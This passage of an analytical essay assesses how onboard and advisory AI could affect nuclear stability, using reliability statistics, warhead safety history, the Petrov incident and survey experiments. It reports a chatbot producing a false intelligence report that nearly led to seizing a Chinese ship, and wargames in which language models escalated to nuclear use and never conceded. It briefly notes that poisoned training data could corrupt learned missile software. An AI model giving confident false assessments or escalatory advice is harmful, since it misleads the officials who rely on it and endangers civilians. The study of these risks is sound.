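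Someone could also tamper with a weapon before its deployment. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an order approved on 5 August, sets rules against this for American nuclear weapons. The department and its contractors must protect the supply chain from components with malicious content, secure the process of writing code, and assess whether anyone has subverted a weapon's parts or software. The order gives equal weight to preventing unauthorised use and preventing sabotage that would stop a weapon from working when leaders want to use it.

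With learned software, inspectors would also have to protect the training data. If someone corrupts the data, the software learns to behave wrongly, and Hruby and Miller warn that this is often hard to detect until the system makes a mistake. Comparing the software in the missile with the approved copy wouldn't reveal the fault, because the approved copy would contain it too.

### What 30 successful flights can show

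Flight testing can build trust in a weapon, but even a perfect record only puts an upper bound on how often its software fails. Suppose the software has an unknown probability p of failing on any flight. If the flights are independent, the probability of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability is 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

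Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 patients and warns that seeing no cases doesn't prove a drug harmless.

| Flights without a failure | Failure rate they still allow | Time needed at one flight a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 7 months |
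| 300 | about 1% | 6 years |
| 3,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 58 years |
| 3 million | about 1 in a million | 58,000 years |

After 30 successful flights, the true failure rate may be far below 10 per cent, but the flights alone can't show that. Real programmes have much less test data. Thirteen test flights of Russia's Burevestnik, for example, could not have ruled out a failure rate of about 21 per cent even if every one had succeeded.

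One failure in 30 flights raises the bound to about 15 per cent. Engineers would then retrain the software, and strictly speaking they would have to start counting again, because retraining can change how the software behaves in situations it used to handle well. An engineer who corrects one rule in a conventional program can often show that the rest is unaffected.

The calculation also overstates what the tests show about the software's reliability, because 30 flights over the same range in good weather aren't 30 independent samples of wartime conditions. Simulation can supply millions of trials, but anything the simulator leaves out will be missing from all of them. An enemy also chooses conditions deliberately. If randomly chosen decoys fooled the software once in a thousand encounters, an enemy who knew which decoy to use would fool it far more often.

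Engineers don't rely on flight tests alone. They also know the physics and test each part separately, so they can trust rule-based software and ordinary hardware long before the statistics of complete flights would justify it. These methods give them less reason to trust a large learned program, because they don't understand its inner workings well enough to predict how it will behave in untested conditions.

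### One in a billion without a billion tests

Designers of American warheads face an even stricter standard. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved on the same day, limits the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. If the conventional explosive in the warhead goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than 4 pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

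Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, traces these limits to 1968 in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. An earlier Pentagon study had recommended much looser limits, including up to a 1 in 125 chance per year of an accidental explosion for atomic bombs.

Nobody could prove such figures by testing whole weapons. Sandia's safety engineers concluded in the late 1960s that there had been too few accidents for meaningful statistics. Weaver counts five American accidents in 1950 and more than 30 accidents and incidents in the following decade, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. By the 3/n rule, 35 such cases would still allow a detonation probability as high as nearly 9 per cent per accident. The early accidents hardly count as tests, because crews kept the nuclear material separate from the bomb until shortly before use.

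The engineers then studied how parts behave in accidents, and found that fire could melt circuit boards and bring wires from opposite sides of a warhead into contact. They filled a room with burnt parts to convince their managers. They then put the critical parts behind a barrier and fitted switches, called strong links, that allow only particular signals through. Other parts, called weak links, are necessary for a detonation but fail in a fire before the barrier does, so the heat disables the weapon while the barrier still works.

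Weaver explains how this can meet the standard. If two safety subsystems each fail once in a thousand cases, and they fail independently, both will fail once in a million. A third such subsystem lowers the figure to one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is impractical for missile flights but may be possible for a small switch on a test bench.

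The multiplication fails if one event can defeat several safeguards. If an event with a probability of one in 10,000 disables both subsystems, the overall probability is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the calculated figure. Something similar nearly happened in 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs, and a single switch prevented a detonation. Strong and weak links spread slowly even after engineers had recommended them, and in 1990 only half of the weapons in the American stockpile had them.

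Flight software contributes very little to meeting these limits. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter in a Department of Defense handbook, distinguishes reliability (what must work) from safety (how things fail). Safety relies mostly on passive devices, which don't have to make a correct decision in an emergency. One strong link opens only for a signal that a person must enter and that the weapon doesn't store, so a navigation program could send the missile to the wrong country without bringing that link any closer to opening.

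But the limits on premature detonation apply only before the enabling signals arrive. After people have enabled the weapon for an attack, the one-in-a-billion figure does not measure the risk that it will explode in the wrong place, so it is not evidence that onboard AI is safe in flight. The limits are also American, and other countries' weapons may not meet them.

Onboard AI might indirectly weaken one safeguard, a second strong link that opens only if the weapon senses the flight its designers expected. The Department of Defense says that a ballistic missile leaves the atmosphere and returns in a predictable way, and that a deviation will disable the weapon. A vehicle that loiters or chooses its own route would give designers a less predictable flight to check.

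### A missile over the wrong country

If a missile flies 3,000 kilometres on a heading that is one degree off, it will land about 50 kilometres to the side of its target. Navigation software normally corrects such an error, but it won't if it assigns high confidence to a wrong position. In Europe or on the Korean peninsula, 50 kilometres can put the missile in another country.

In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that came down in Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons. India took two days to acknowledge the accident publicly. Pakistan protested but didn't retaliate. It was a single missile, fired in peacetime, and it killed nobody. Pakistan's leaders might have been less patient during a war, with other missiles in the air and no explanation from India.

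Like any missile whose target is unclear, an off-course missile most endangers crisis stability if the country it is flying over fears losing its own nuclear force. If the unexpected flight triggers the missile's locks, it may not explode, but the officers watching it on radar wouldn't know that.

### The wrong target in a limited war

A strike on the wrong target would be particularly dangerous in a limited war. Suppose a government uses a few nuclear weapons against warships and remote airfields, hoping to end the war without attacks on cities. The enemy would judge its restraint mainly by its choice of targets. If the software in one weapon misidentifies a port as a naval formation, the enemy will see an attack on a city and may respond in kind. To use invented figures, if each of five weapons had a 2 per cent chance of striking the wrong target, the chance of at least one such error would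 be about 10 per cent. Software that is acceptable for a conventional missile might therefore not be acceptable for a nuclear one.

None of the safety devices would help here, because people would have enabled the weapon properly. Of all the errors a single weapon could make, this one seems the most likely to turn a limited nuclear war into a general one. But a limited nuclear war might spread even if every weapon hit its intended target, and weapons with older guidance can also miss. Onboard AI adds a distinct risk only if it selects or recognises the target, and most nuclear targets don't need recognising.

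### A weapon that doesn't work

A nuclear weapon that fails to explode spares the people at its target. How the failure affects stability depends on who suspects it beforehand. If neither side does, deterrence works as before until someone launches. If the owner has doubts, it may build more missiles or plan to use them earlier. If the enemy thinks it has found a reliable way to fool the software, it may believe it could survive retaliation, which gives it a reason to strike first.

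Learned software can make missiles fail together because every missile carries a copy of the same program. If each missile in a force of 100 has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the force will lose about five missiles and almost never more than 15. If the failures come from one flaw in the shared software, there is a 5 per cent chance of losing all 100. The expected loss is the same either way, but only the shared flaw poses a real risk of losing the whole second strike. A government could reduce this risk by keeping different software, or older guidance, on some of its missiles.

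### Simple code, confined AI and human error

Defenders of onboard software can reply that much of it doesn't need machine learning. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a short rule-based program obeys its specification for every possible input, which no number of test flights could show.

A proof can show that software meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds into flight because navigation software from the older Ariane 4, which used no machine learning, couldn't handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. The backup computer ran the same software and had failed in the same way. Rules also need constant updating to deal with new situations, as SIPRI points out, so rule-based software is much better suited to following a preset route than to telling an aircraft carrier from a tanker.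 It is easiest to verify in jobs like route-following, where machine learning would add the least.

Designers could also confine learned software to tasks such as recognising terrain or adjusting the control surfaces, and use separate hardware for arming so that the software can't arm the weapon. A short rule-based program could check each turn the learned software proposed and reject any that would take the missile outside a corridor set by people. These limits would be a real improvement and could probably keep the risk of an accidental detonation about where it is now.

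Confinement does less to prevent an attack on the wrong place. A corridor 100 kilometres wide can contain many towns, and a narrow one would prevent much of the evasion that made AI attractive. The checking program also needs an accurate position for the missile. If it used the same false satellite signal as the learned software, it would not detect the error. Designers would also face the "always/never" dilemma again when deciding what happens if the missile leaves the corridor. Disarming it protects third countries, but an enemy who could push missiles off course might then disarm an entire retaliatory strike.

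People make mistakes too. Weaver writes that a crew member could arm a safety switch on an early bomb by bumping it, or by playing with it when bored. In 1980 a repairman in Arkansas dropped a wrench socket down a missile silo, puncturing the missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded hours later and killed one person, but the warhead stayed intact. An Indian inquiry blamed the 2022 launch on officers who hadn't followed procedures. In his chapter for Boulanin, Horowitz expects automation to make some nuclear operations safer, particularly simple, repetitive tasks in which people make errors because they are tired, angry or distracted.

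Human error is a good reason to automate maintenance checks, but a weaker reason to let software choose a target. A flaw in shared software can affect every missile at once, whereas a bored crew member endangers only one aircraft. Ballistic missiles have no crew on board, so the argument about human error applies mainly to bombers, submarines and the uncrewed platforms that might replace them.

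## How AI advice to commanders can destabilise

Human review of AI advice helps only if the reviewer has time, can see the evidence and is willing to doubt the AI. In 2026 American officials caught a serious error that AI had helped create, but only at the last moment.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September, and Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells it in detail.

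The military had aircraft in the air and armed personnel preparing to board and seize the ship when officials looked at the report more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

Using AI to format the report may have done as much harm as the original mistake. An odd claim that would raise questions in a chat window looks as if colleagues have already checked it when it appears in a standard report. Intelligence experts told CNN that the US government has no single standard for verifying what these tools produce, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China with false intel*.

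The story relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't comment. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying. China might only have protested a boarding. The chatbot had no connection to nuclear command, but a clash at sea between two nuclear powers could plausibly start a conventional war that might turn nuclear. Biddle (2026) stresses in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the AI was under direct human supervision when it misled the military.

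### How an error could reach a president

A similar error could pass through a nuclear warning system in minutes. Suppose a satellite detects heat from a burning fuel depot near a missile base, and learned software labels it a probable launch. An analyst can still open the image and check whether the hot spot is moving. Other software then combines the label with reports of troop movements and drafts an assessment that an attack is probably under way. An officer can ask for radar confirmation, but a real missile might not rise above the radar's horizon for several minutes, so an empty screen would not rule out an attack. A planning tool then lists possible responses and the time left for each, and the leader hears a summary by telephone.

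At each step, people have less of the evidence that would expose the mistake. The analyst has a picture of a fire, while the leader hears only "probable attack". If a second agency's software uses the first agency's label as an input, the leader may also think that the two agencies reached the same conclusion independently.

A simple calculation shows why independence between sensors matters. Let p be the chance of a real attack on a given day and f the chance of a false alarm. If the system never misses a real attack, the probability that an alarm is genuine is about p/(p + f). If p is one in a million and f is one in 10,000 (both invented values), that probability is about 1 per cent. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rate agrees, f² replaces f and the probability rises to about 99 per cent. If the second sensor only repeats the first one's mistake, the probability stays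 at about 1 per cent, though the leader may believe it is 99 per cent.

In a severe crisis, p might be one in 1,000, and a single alarm would then be genuine about 91 per cent of the time, so leaders are right to take warnings more seriously. But f would probably rise too, because both sides would be moving forces in ways the software had rarely encountered. Chatham House considers the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

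### Petrov's judgement in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm before anyone could confirm that. He thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

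Petrov could correct the machine because he knew things it could not take into account, had a few minutes to think, and could report his own view. An advisory system might make it harder for an officer in his position to do the same, for instance by giving him a finished assessment that already seemed to combine several sources. Parke (2023), who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argues that applying AI to nuclear weapons makes it more likely that next time nobody will stop the launch.

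Petrov's case is weaker evidence against AI than it may seem. The automated system he corrected did not use machine learning, and better software might have recognised the reflection. His superiors could also have rejected the warning if he had passed it on. His reasoning about the five missiles was sensible in 1983, but it would have misled him if the United States had really launched a small attack.

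### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. It can lead someone to act on a false alarm, or to miss a real danger because the machine hasn't flagged it. Nuclear analysts usually worry about false alarms, but a state that discovered its software had missed a real launch might also lose confidence in its warning system and put its forces on higher alert.

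The bias can be deadly even with simple software. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen. British investigators found that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested over-reliance on AI, or automation bias, in a 2024 study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a decision aid. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers are similar, a short introductory course could make them worse at checking AI advice.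 But the participants were members of the public, and no published experiment seems to have tested officers who handle nuclear warnings.

*AI for Military Decision Making* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends more thorough training. It says that operators should learn a system's limitations as well as its capabilities, that those involved in lethal operations should have to pass an examination, and that units using such systems should requalify regularly.

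Even a well-trained officer needs reasons and time to question a recommendation. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that people can keep formal authority over the use of force while time pressure, mental limits and the system's opacity leave them little influence over the decision. They use nuclear early warning as an example. A language model can write an explanation for its recommendation, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it, so a persuasive explanation could make the officer less careful.

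SIPRI warns that opaque AI recommendations can bias people towards acting. A likely reason is that an officer who overrules a correct warning could be blamed for a national catastrophe, while one who passes on a false warning can say he followed the system. People may also rely on AI most when they have the least time to check it. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher quoted by Common Dreams, says that extremely compressed timelines may give military planners "stronger incentives to rely on AI".

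### Three language models in 21 nuclear crises

The advice the models would give is a separate question. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Nine games had no deadline, and in the other 12 the models knew when the crisis would end.

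On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models couldn't see. Tactical nuclear use started at 450, strategic nuclear threats started at 850, and all-out nuclear war was 1,000. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew.

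| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or more | 850 or more | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, which scores 1,000. It reached that score in two games because simulated accidents raised its chosen actions from 725 and 950. Gemini chose all-out war once.

Press accounts disagree about what the most quoted figure in Payne's study, 95 per cent, refers to, partly because the paper uses it for two different things. Payne first writes that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing, in 95 per cent of games, and later that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) says that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. Computer Weekly's *AI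 chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives the figure once for nuclear strikes and once for "nuclear signalling".

Both statements could be true, since 95 per cent of 21 games is 20 games. But the second seems to be based on a count of every game in which either side reached a score of 450 or more, and some actions above that score are only threats. In one game, Claude described a strategic nuclear threat, which scores 850, as "staying below actual nuclear use". The count may also include accidents. It is safer to say that nuclear weapons were used in at most 20 of the 21 games.

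No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. An AI adviser that behaved the same way might leave concessions out of the options it gives a leader.

GPT-5.2 also played differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached 450 only 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it reached 450 in every game and won 75 per cent of its games against them. Officers who tested such a model in exercises without time pressure might therefore get quite different advice when a real leader had minutes to decide. Payne notes that he couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories they came with.

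The prompts may have encouraged aggression in other ways too. Some told a model that its opportunity might not come again, and one of the leaders had an unpredictable personality. Every game also ended with a winner, whereas real leaders may be content for a crisis to end without one. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

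Other experiments have had similar results. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the way the researchers framed the scenario strongly affected them. Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, saw a "disturbing pattern" when she gave five language models the role of strategic decision-makers. All these games test models acting as leaders, so they don't measure how often a human leader would follow a model's advice, though a model acting as an adviser might show the same habits.

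### Experienced officials in a simulated crisis

In 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran games, described in its paper *Algorithmic Stability*, in which 29 people played out a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. Each player had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups with the same information, except that only one group knew how far the rival had adopted AI. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.

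CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups' first responses. In both groups, more than 60 per cent of players combined different kinds of response. The group that didn't know about the rival's AI wanted more diplomatic contact to clear up the uncertainty. CSIS takes this as evidence against the idea that AI inevitably escalates crises.

The result is reassuring, but the evidence is fairly weak. With about 15 players per group, a study would probably not detect a difference if 25 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another chose a particular response. The games also tested the effect of knowing about a rival's AI, and no player received advice from an AI system. CSIS has since published *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, but that study tests language models, not officials.

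A better experiment would give officers the same crisis with and without AI advice, make some of the advice wrong, and count how many decisions changed. It still couldn't reproduce the fear of a real nuclear attack. Fear might make leaders more cautious than players in a game, or more willing to accept a confident answer from a machine.

In later rounds of the CSIS games, players had to choose which part of the rival's military network to attack, such as its sensors or communications. CSIS warns that blinding a nuclear rival could cause escalation. SIPRI notes that the United States uses its early-warning satellites to detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. An AI system that helps plan a conventional war might recommend such a satellite as an efficient target without taking into account that it also watches for nuclear launches. This advice could start a nuclear crisis even if every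 statement in it were true.

### What better advice could prevent

CSIS argues that writers who call AI destabilising often overlook the value of better information, and that nobody had properly tested their claims. Military crises can grow because each side misreads the other's actions. If AI helped analysts recognise that a rival's troop movements were part of a routine exercise, leaders would have less reason to prepare for war.

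CSIS also expects machine-learning software to be slow to predict war, because wars are rare in its training data. This might be true of a general forecasting tool, but it is less convincing for a warning system, whose designers choose how much evidence triggers an alarm. They may set that level low because missing a real attack could be catastrophic.

AI could still reduce false alarms, and with them the opportunities for someone to make a terrible decision. In the earlier peacetime example, the system raises a false alarm about every 27 years. If AI made them ten times rarer, there would be one about every 270 years, and the chance that an alarm was genuine would rise from about 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. However, a crew that never saw a false alarm would get no practice in doubting the system, so it would need drills with deliberate errors.

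Faster analysis could also give leaders more time. If they normally have 15 minutes to decide and AI saves three minutes of analysis, they could have 18. They might use the extra time to wait for radar data or call the other side. But they gain nothing if their own staff bring the decision forward in response, or if the rival uses AI to attack faster. SIPRI is concerned that military AI could push leaders to react more quickly. Governments can partly prevent this by reserving the time saved for checking the warning.

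The argument for AI is perhaps strongest in communications, because software there can help without judging an adversary's intentions. It could learn a military network's normal traffic, detect a failing relay or an intrusion, and reroute messages. Leaders who trust that their orders will get through after an attack have less reason to launch at the first warning or to delegate launch authority in advance. The main danger is that the software might mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage during a crisis.

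### Slovic and Lin on accurate advice

More accurate AI wouldn't solve every problem with its advice. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that today's AI can raise nuclear risk through its effect on human judgement. Paul Slovic, a psychologist known for his work on risk perception, and Herbert Lin emphasise "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

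*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent in a separate group told it would kill 2 million.

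The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for the larger strike, which would kill 2 million people, fell to 5.1 per cent, but total support for using nuclear weapons rose to 40 per cent, mostly for the smaller strike. The larger strike seems to have made the smaller one look moderate.

This matters for AI that prepares options, because adding an extreme option to the list could change a leader's choice even if every casualty estimate were accurate. Slovic and Lin also worry about how much information AI can produce and how quickly it arrives. In one of their hypothetical examples, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving and quickly alerts a worried official, who interprets the ambiguous movement as possible preparation for an attack.

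McDermott (2026) lists overconfidence and the "illusion of validity", or unwarranted confidence in one's own judgement, among the biases that already affect leaders. She expects new weapons, including those that use AI, to add time pressure and misperception. A polished AI assessment could strengthen the illusion of validity by turning scattered reports into a convincing story.

The survey is weaker evidence about AI than about people, because none of the participants received AI advice, and human staff could have presented the same options with the same effect. The participants were also ordinary citizens who would never have to give the order. Slovic and Lin have good evidence that the way accurate facts are presented can distort a nuclear choice, but they don't show that AI would make the distortion worse. A well-designed system might even reduce numbing by explaining what 2 million deaths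 would mean, or by showing alternatives to a nuclear strike.

### Is advice safe while people decide?

Some analysts think the danger is small as long as people make the final decision. *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites a 2025 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Its researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in command and control, but that this could change if states put AI into the decision chain or if AI gained unauthorised access to it.

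Codes and two-person rules would probably prevent AI from launching a weapon on its own, and several nuclear states have promised that humans will keep making the launch decision. But the codes and rules won't stop a genuine order given for a bad reason. If a president ordered a launch because of a false warning from AI, the crews would have no way of knowing that AI had made a mistake.

Leaders have always had to work with bad intelligence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of false claims about weapons of mass destruction, a mistake people made without AI. Leaders can also demand confirmation, and officials did eventually check in the case of the Chinese ship. But incoming missiles would not leave them the extra hour they could spend checking on an intercepted ship.

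The number of people who could introduce an error is also growing. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give AI tools to about 3 million military and civilian staff, according to Ynetnews. Few of them work with nuclear weapons, but their reports can end up in a briefing for someone who does. As of September 2025, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to use AI in nuclear command, Hirsh reports. Schneider fears that officials could get a warning from a flawed AI system that nuclear conflict was unavoidable, according to Futurism. Decision-makers would be much better protected if staff marked AI contributions in every report and could quickly check the original evidence.

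## Comparing onboard AI, advisory AI and automated launch

Testing the claim that onboard AI is more destabilising than advisory AI requires assessing both on the same terms. Hruby and Miller did so in 2021, comparing five uses of AI in nuclear forces by benefit, risk and effect on strategic stability.

### Five uses of AI, ranked by judgement

| Use of AI | Benefit | Risk | Effect on stability |
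|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable communication | Highest in nuclear command | Lowest in nuclear command | Likely stabilising |
| Decision support | Real | Relatively low | Likely stabilising, with care |
| Early warning | Real | Significant, because training data are scarce | Depends on the sensors |
| Fully autonomous nuclear weapons | Some operational benefits | High | Destabilising |
| Automated retaliatory launch | More certain retaliation | Highest in nuclear command | Most destabilising in nuclear command |

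Using AI in communication compares well partly because conventional and nuclear forces share networks. An attack on a conventional network could damage the links that carry nuclear orders, and in 2021 both American and Russian doctrine allowed a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure. If software quickly found another route for the messages, leaders would have less reason to escalate. But Hruby and Miller warn that it could be destabilising if only one side had effective AI defences against hacking.

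They expect decision support to help by giving leaders a fuller picture, for example by showing that no massive attack was under way while panic spread on social media. They worry that a wrong analysis could pass from a conventional system into nuclear command. In 2020 General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the updated nuclear command network would overlap with a new network for conventional forces, and that the two would have to exchange information.

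For early warning, Hruby and Miller's rating depends on which sensors the AI is connected to. With today's satellites and radars, they think AI would probably be stabilising if engineers managed the risk of false results. A new sensor network that could follow hypersonic missiles is harder to judge, because Washington would see it as a way to gain warning time, but Moscow would see it as a step towards shooting the missiles down.

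Hruby and Miller think that the unpredictability of fully autonomous weapons tends to cancel the benefit of better evasion, and that hacking and other failures add to the danger.

All of this is expert judgement. Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories and knew American nuclear weapons very well, but she and Miller had no failure rates to compare and didn't test how an adversary would react. The ranking also supports less of the claim than it seems to, because the only onboard AI it includes is *fully* autonomous nuclear weapons, and Hruby and Miller found that none existed. A missile that uses AI to manoeuvre towards a target people chose is a much likelier form of onboard AI, but it isn't ranked separately.

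Their rating of decision support may also be out of date. In 2021 they were thinking mainly of software that sorts drone video and combines sensor data. A chatbot that writes persuasive conclusions, like the one that produced the false report about the Chinese ship, might deserve a worse rating.

### Later assessments

A later paper, *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026), is less favourable to advisory AI. Zatsepina accepts that AI could in theory improve warning and diplomacy, but argues that these benefits require transparent software, agreed rules and mutual trust, which rival nuclear states rarely have. She concludes that AI is destabilising under current conditions. She is most concerned about software that works as designed but misreads an adversary. Russia and NATO countries understand deterrence differently, so a system built on Western assumptions might mistake a Russian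 warning for preparation for an attack.

Her argument is conceptual and draws on Russian doctrine and leaders' statements. She makes no claim about what AI Russia uses in nuclear decisions. She writes about decision-making rather than weapons, so she gives a reason to rate advisory AI lower than Hruby and Miller did, but not to rate it below onboard AI.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability. He gives plausible arguments that AI could strengthen or weaken stability, both in early warning and on uncrewed nuclear platforms. He still expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take the greatest risks with AI. If he is right, the effect could differ between the United States and North Korea, and a single ranking for all nine nuclear states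 would hide this.

### Perimeter and the case for automated launch

Automated launch does worst in Hruby and Miller's comparison of uses in nuclear command, and the Soviet Perimeter system shows why.

By the usual account, Soviet commanders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. It would then monitor radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found that its link to the leadership was dead, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a protected bunker. They could then fire rockets that, in flight, would transmit launch codes to the missile silos. Horowitz notes that experts still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some media reports claim that Russia has since added AI, but nobody has confirmed them.

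Guaranteed retaliation could be stabilising, because an attacker could not prevent it by killing the leaders. But a system that relies on detecting explosions and lost communications can be wrong about what caused them. Hruby and Miller cite the risk researcher Anthony Barrett, who suggests that Perimeter could register a meteorite strike as a nuclear attack, or respond wrongly if terrorists cut its communications.

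A country can protect its ability to retaliate in other ways. James Winnefeld, a retired American admiral, has proposed that the president decide how to respond while missiles appear to be on their way, in case the attack kills him or her. The forces would carry out that decision only after several nuclear explosions had been confirmed and some hours had passed. A human would still make the decision during the apparent attack, and a false alarm would be much less likely to cause a launch.

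The fear that automated launch could start a nuclear war no leader ordered doesn't transfer easily to onboard AI, though people often use it as an argument against onboard AI. Software that steers a missile after a leader has ordered its launch can't start such a war, however badly it performs. Onboard AI also lacks the claimed benefit of automated launch, which is to guarantee retaliation if everyone who could order it is dead. The two cases overlap when an uncrewed platform on patrol has instructions to attack if it loses contact.

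### Would an automated threat work?

A government might also want automated launch to win a crisis. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares nuclear threats to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Handing the decision to a computer is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car, since the consequences won't deter a computer unless someone has programmed it to take them into account.

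Three survey experiments in Britain tested this idea. Participants read that it was 2030 and Russia had invaded Estonia. President Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, AI would launch a weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Participants who read this second version were also told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

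In the first survey, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences from the second survey that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override. In October 2024, they gave both versions, with the softer wording, to 117 members of parliament (MPs) in random order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives the detailed results for the MPs.

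| Effect of automating the threat | First public survey | Second public survey | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to carry it out | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| People are less willing to defy it | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |
| Accidental nuclear use seems more likely | Yes, by over 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear effect (28.2% against 26.3%) |

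In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about the human-controlled one. Among the 117 MPs, the average shift was only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The 9-percentage-point difference is in the share who supported defying Russia, and amounts to about ten MPs.

The MPs became less willing to defy Russia even though they didn't find the automated threat more believable, while the public in the second survey showed the opposite pattern. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought it would be easier to justify backing down from a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them. Chance could also have contributed, since there were so few MPs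 and the shift was so small.

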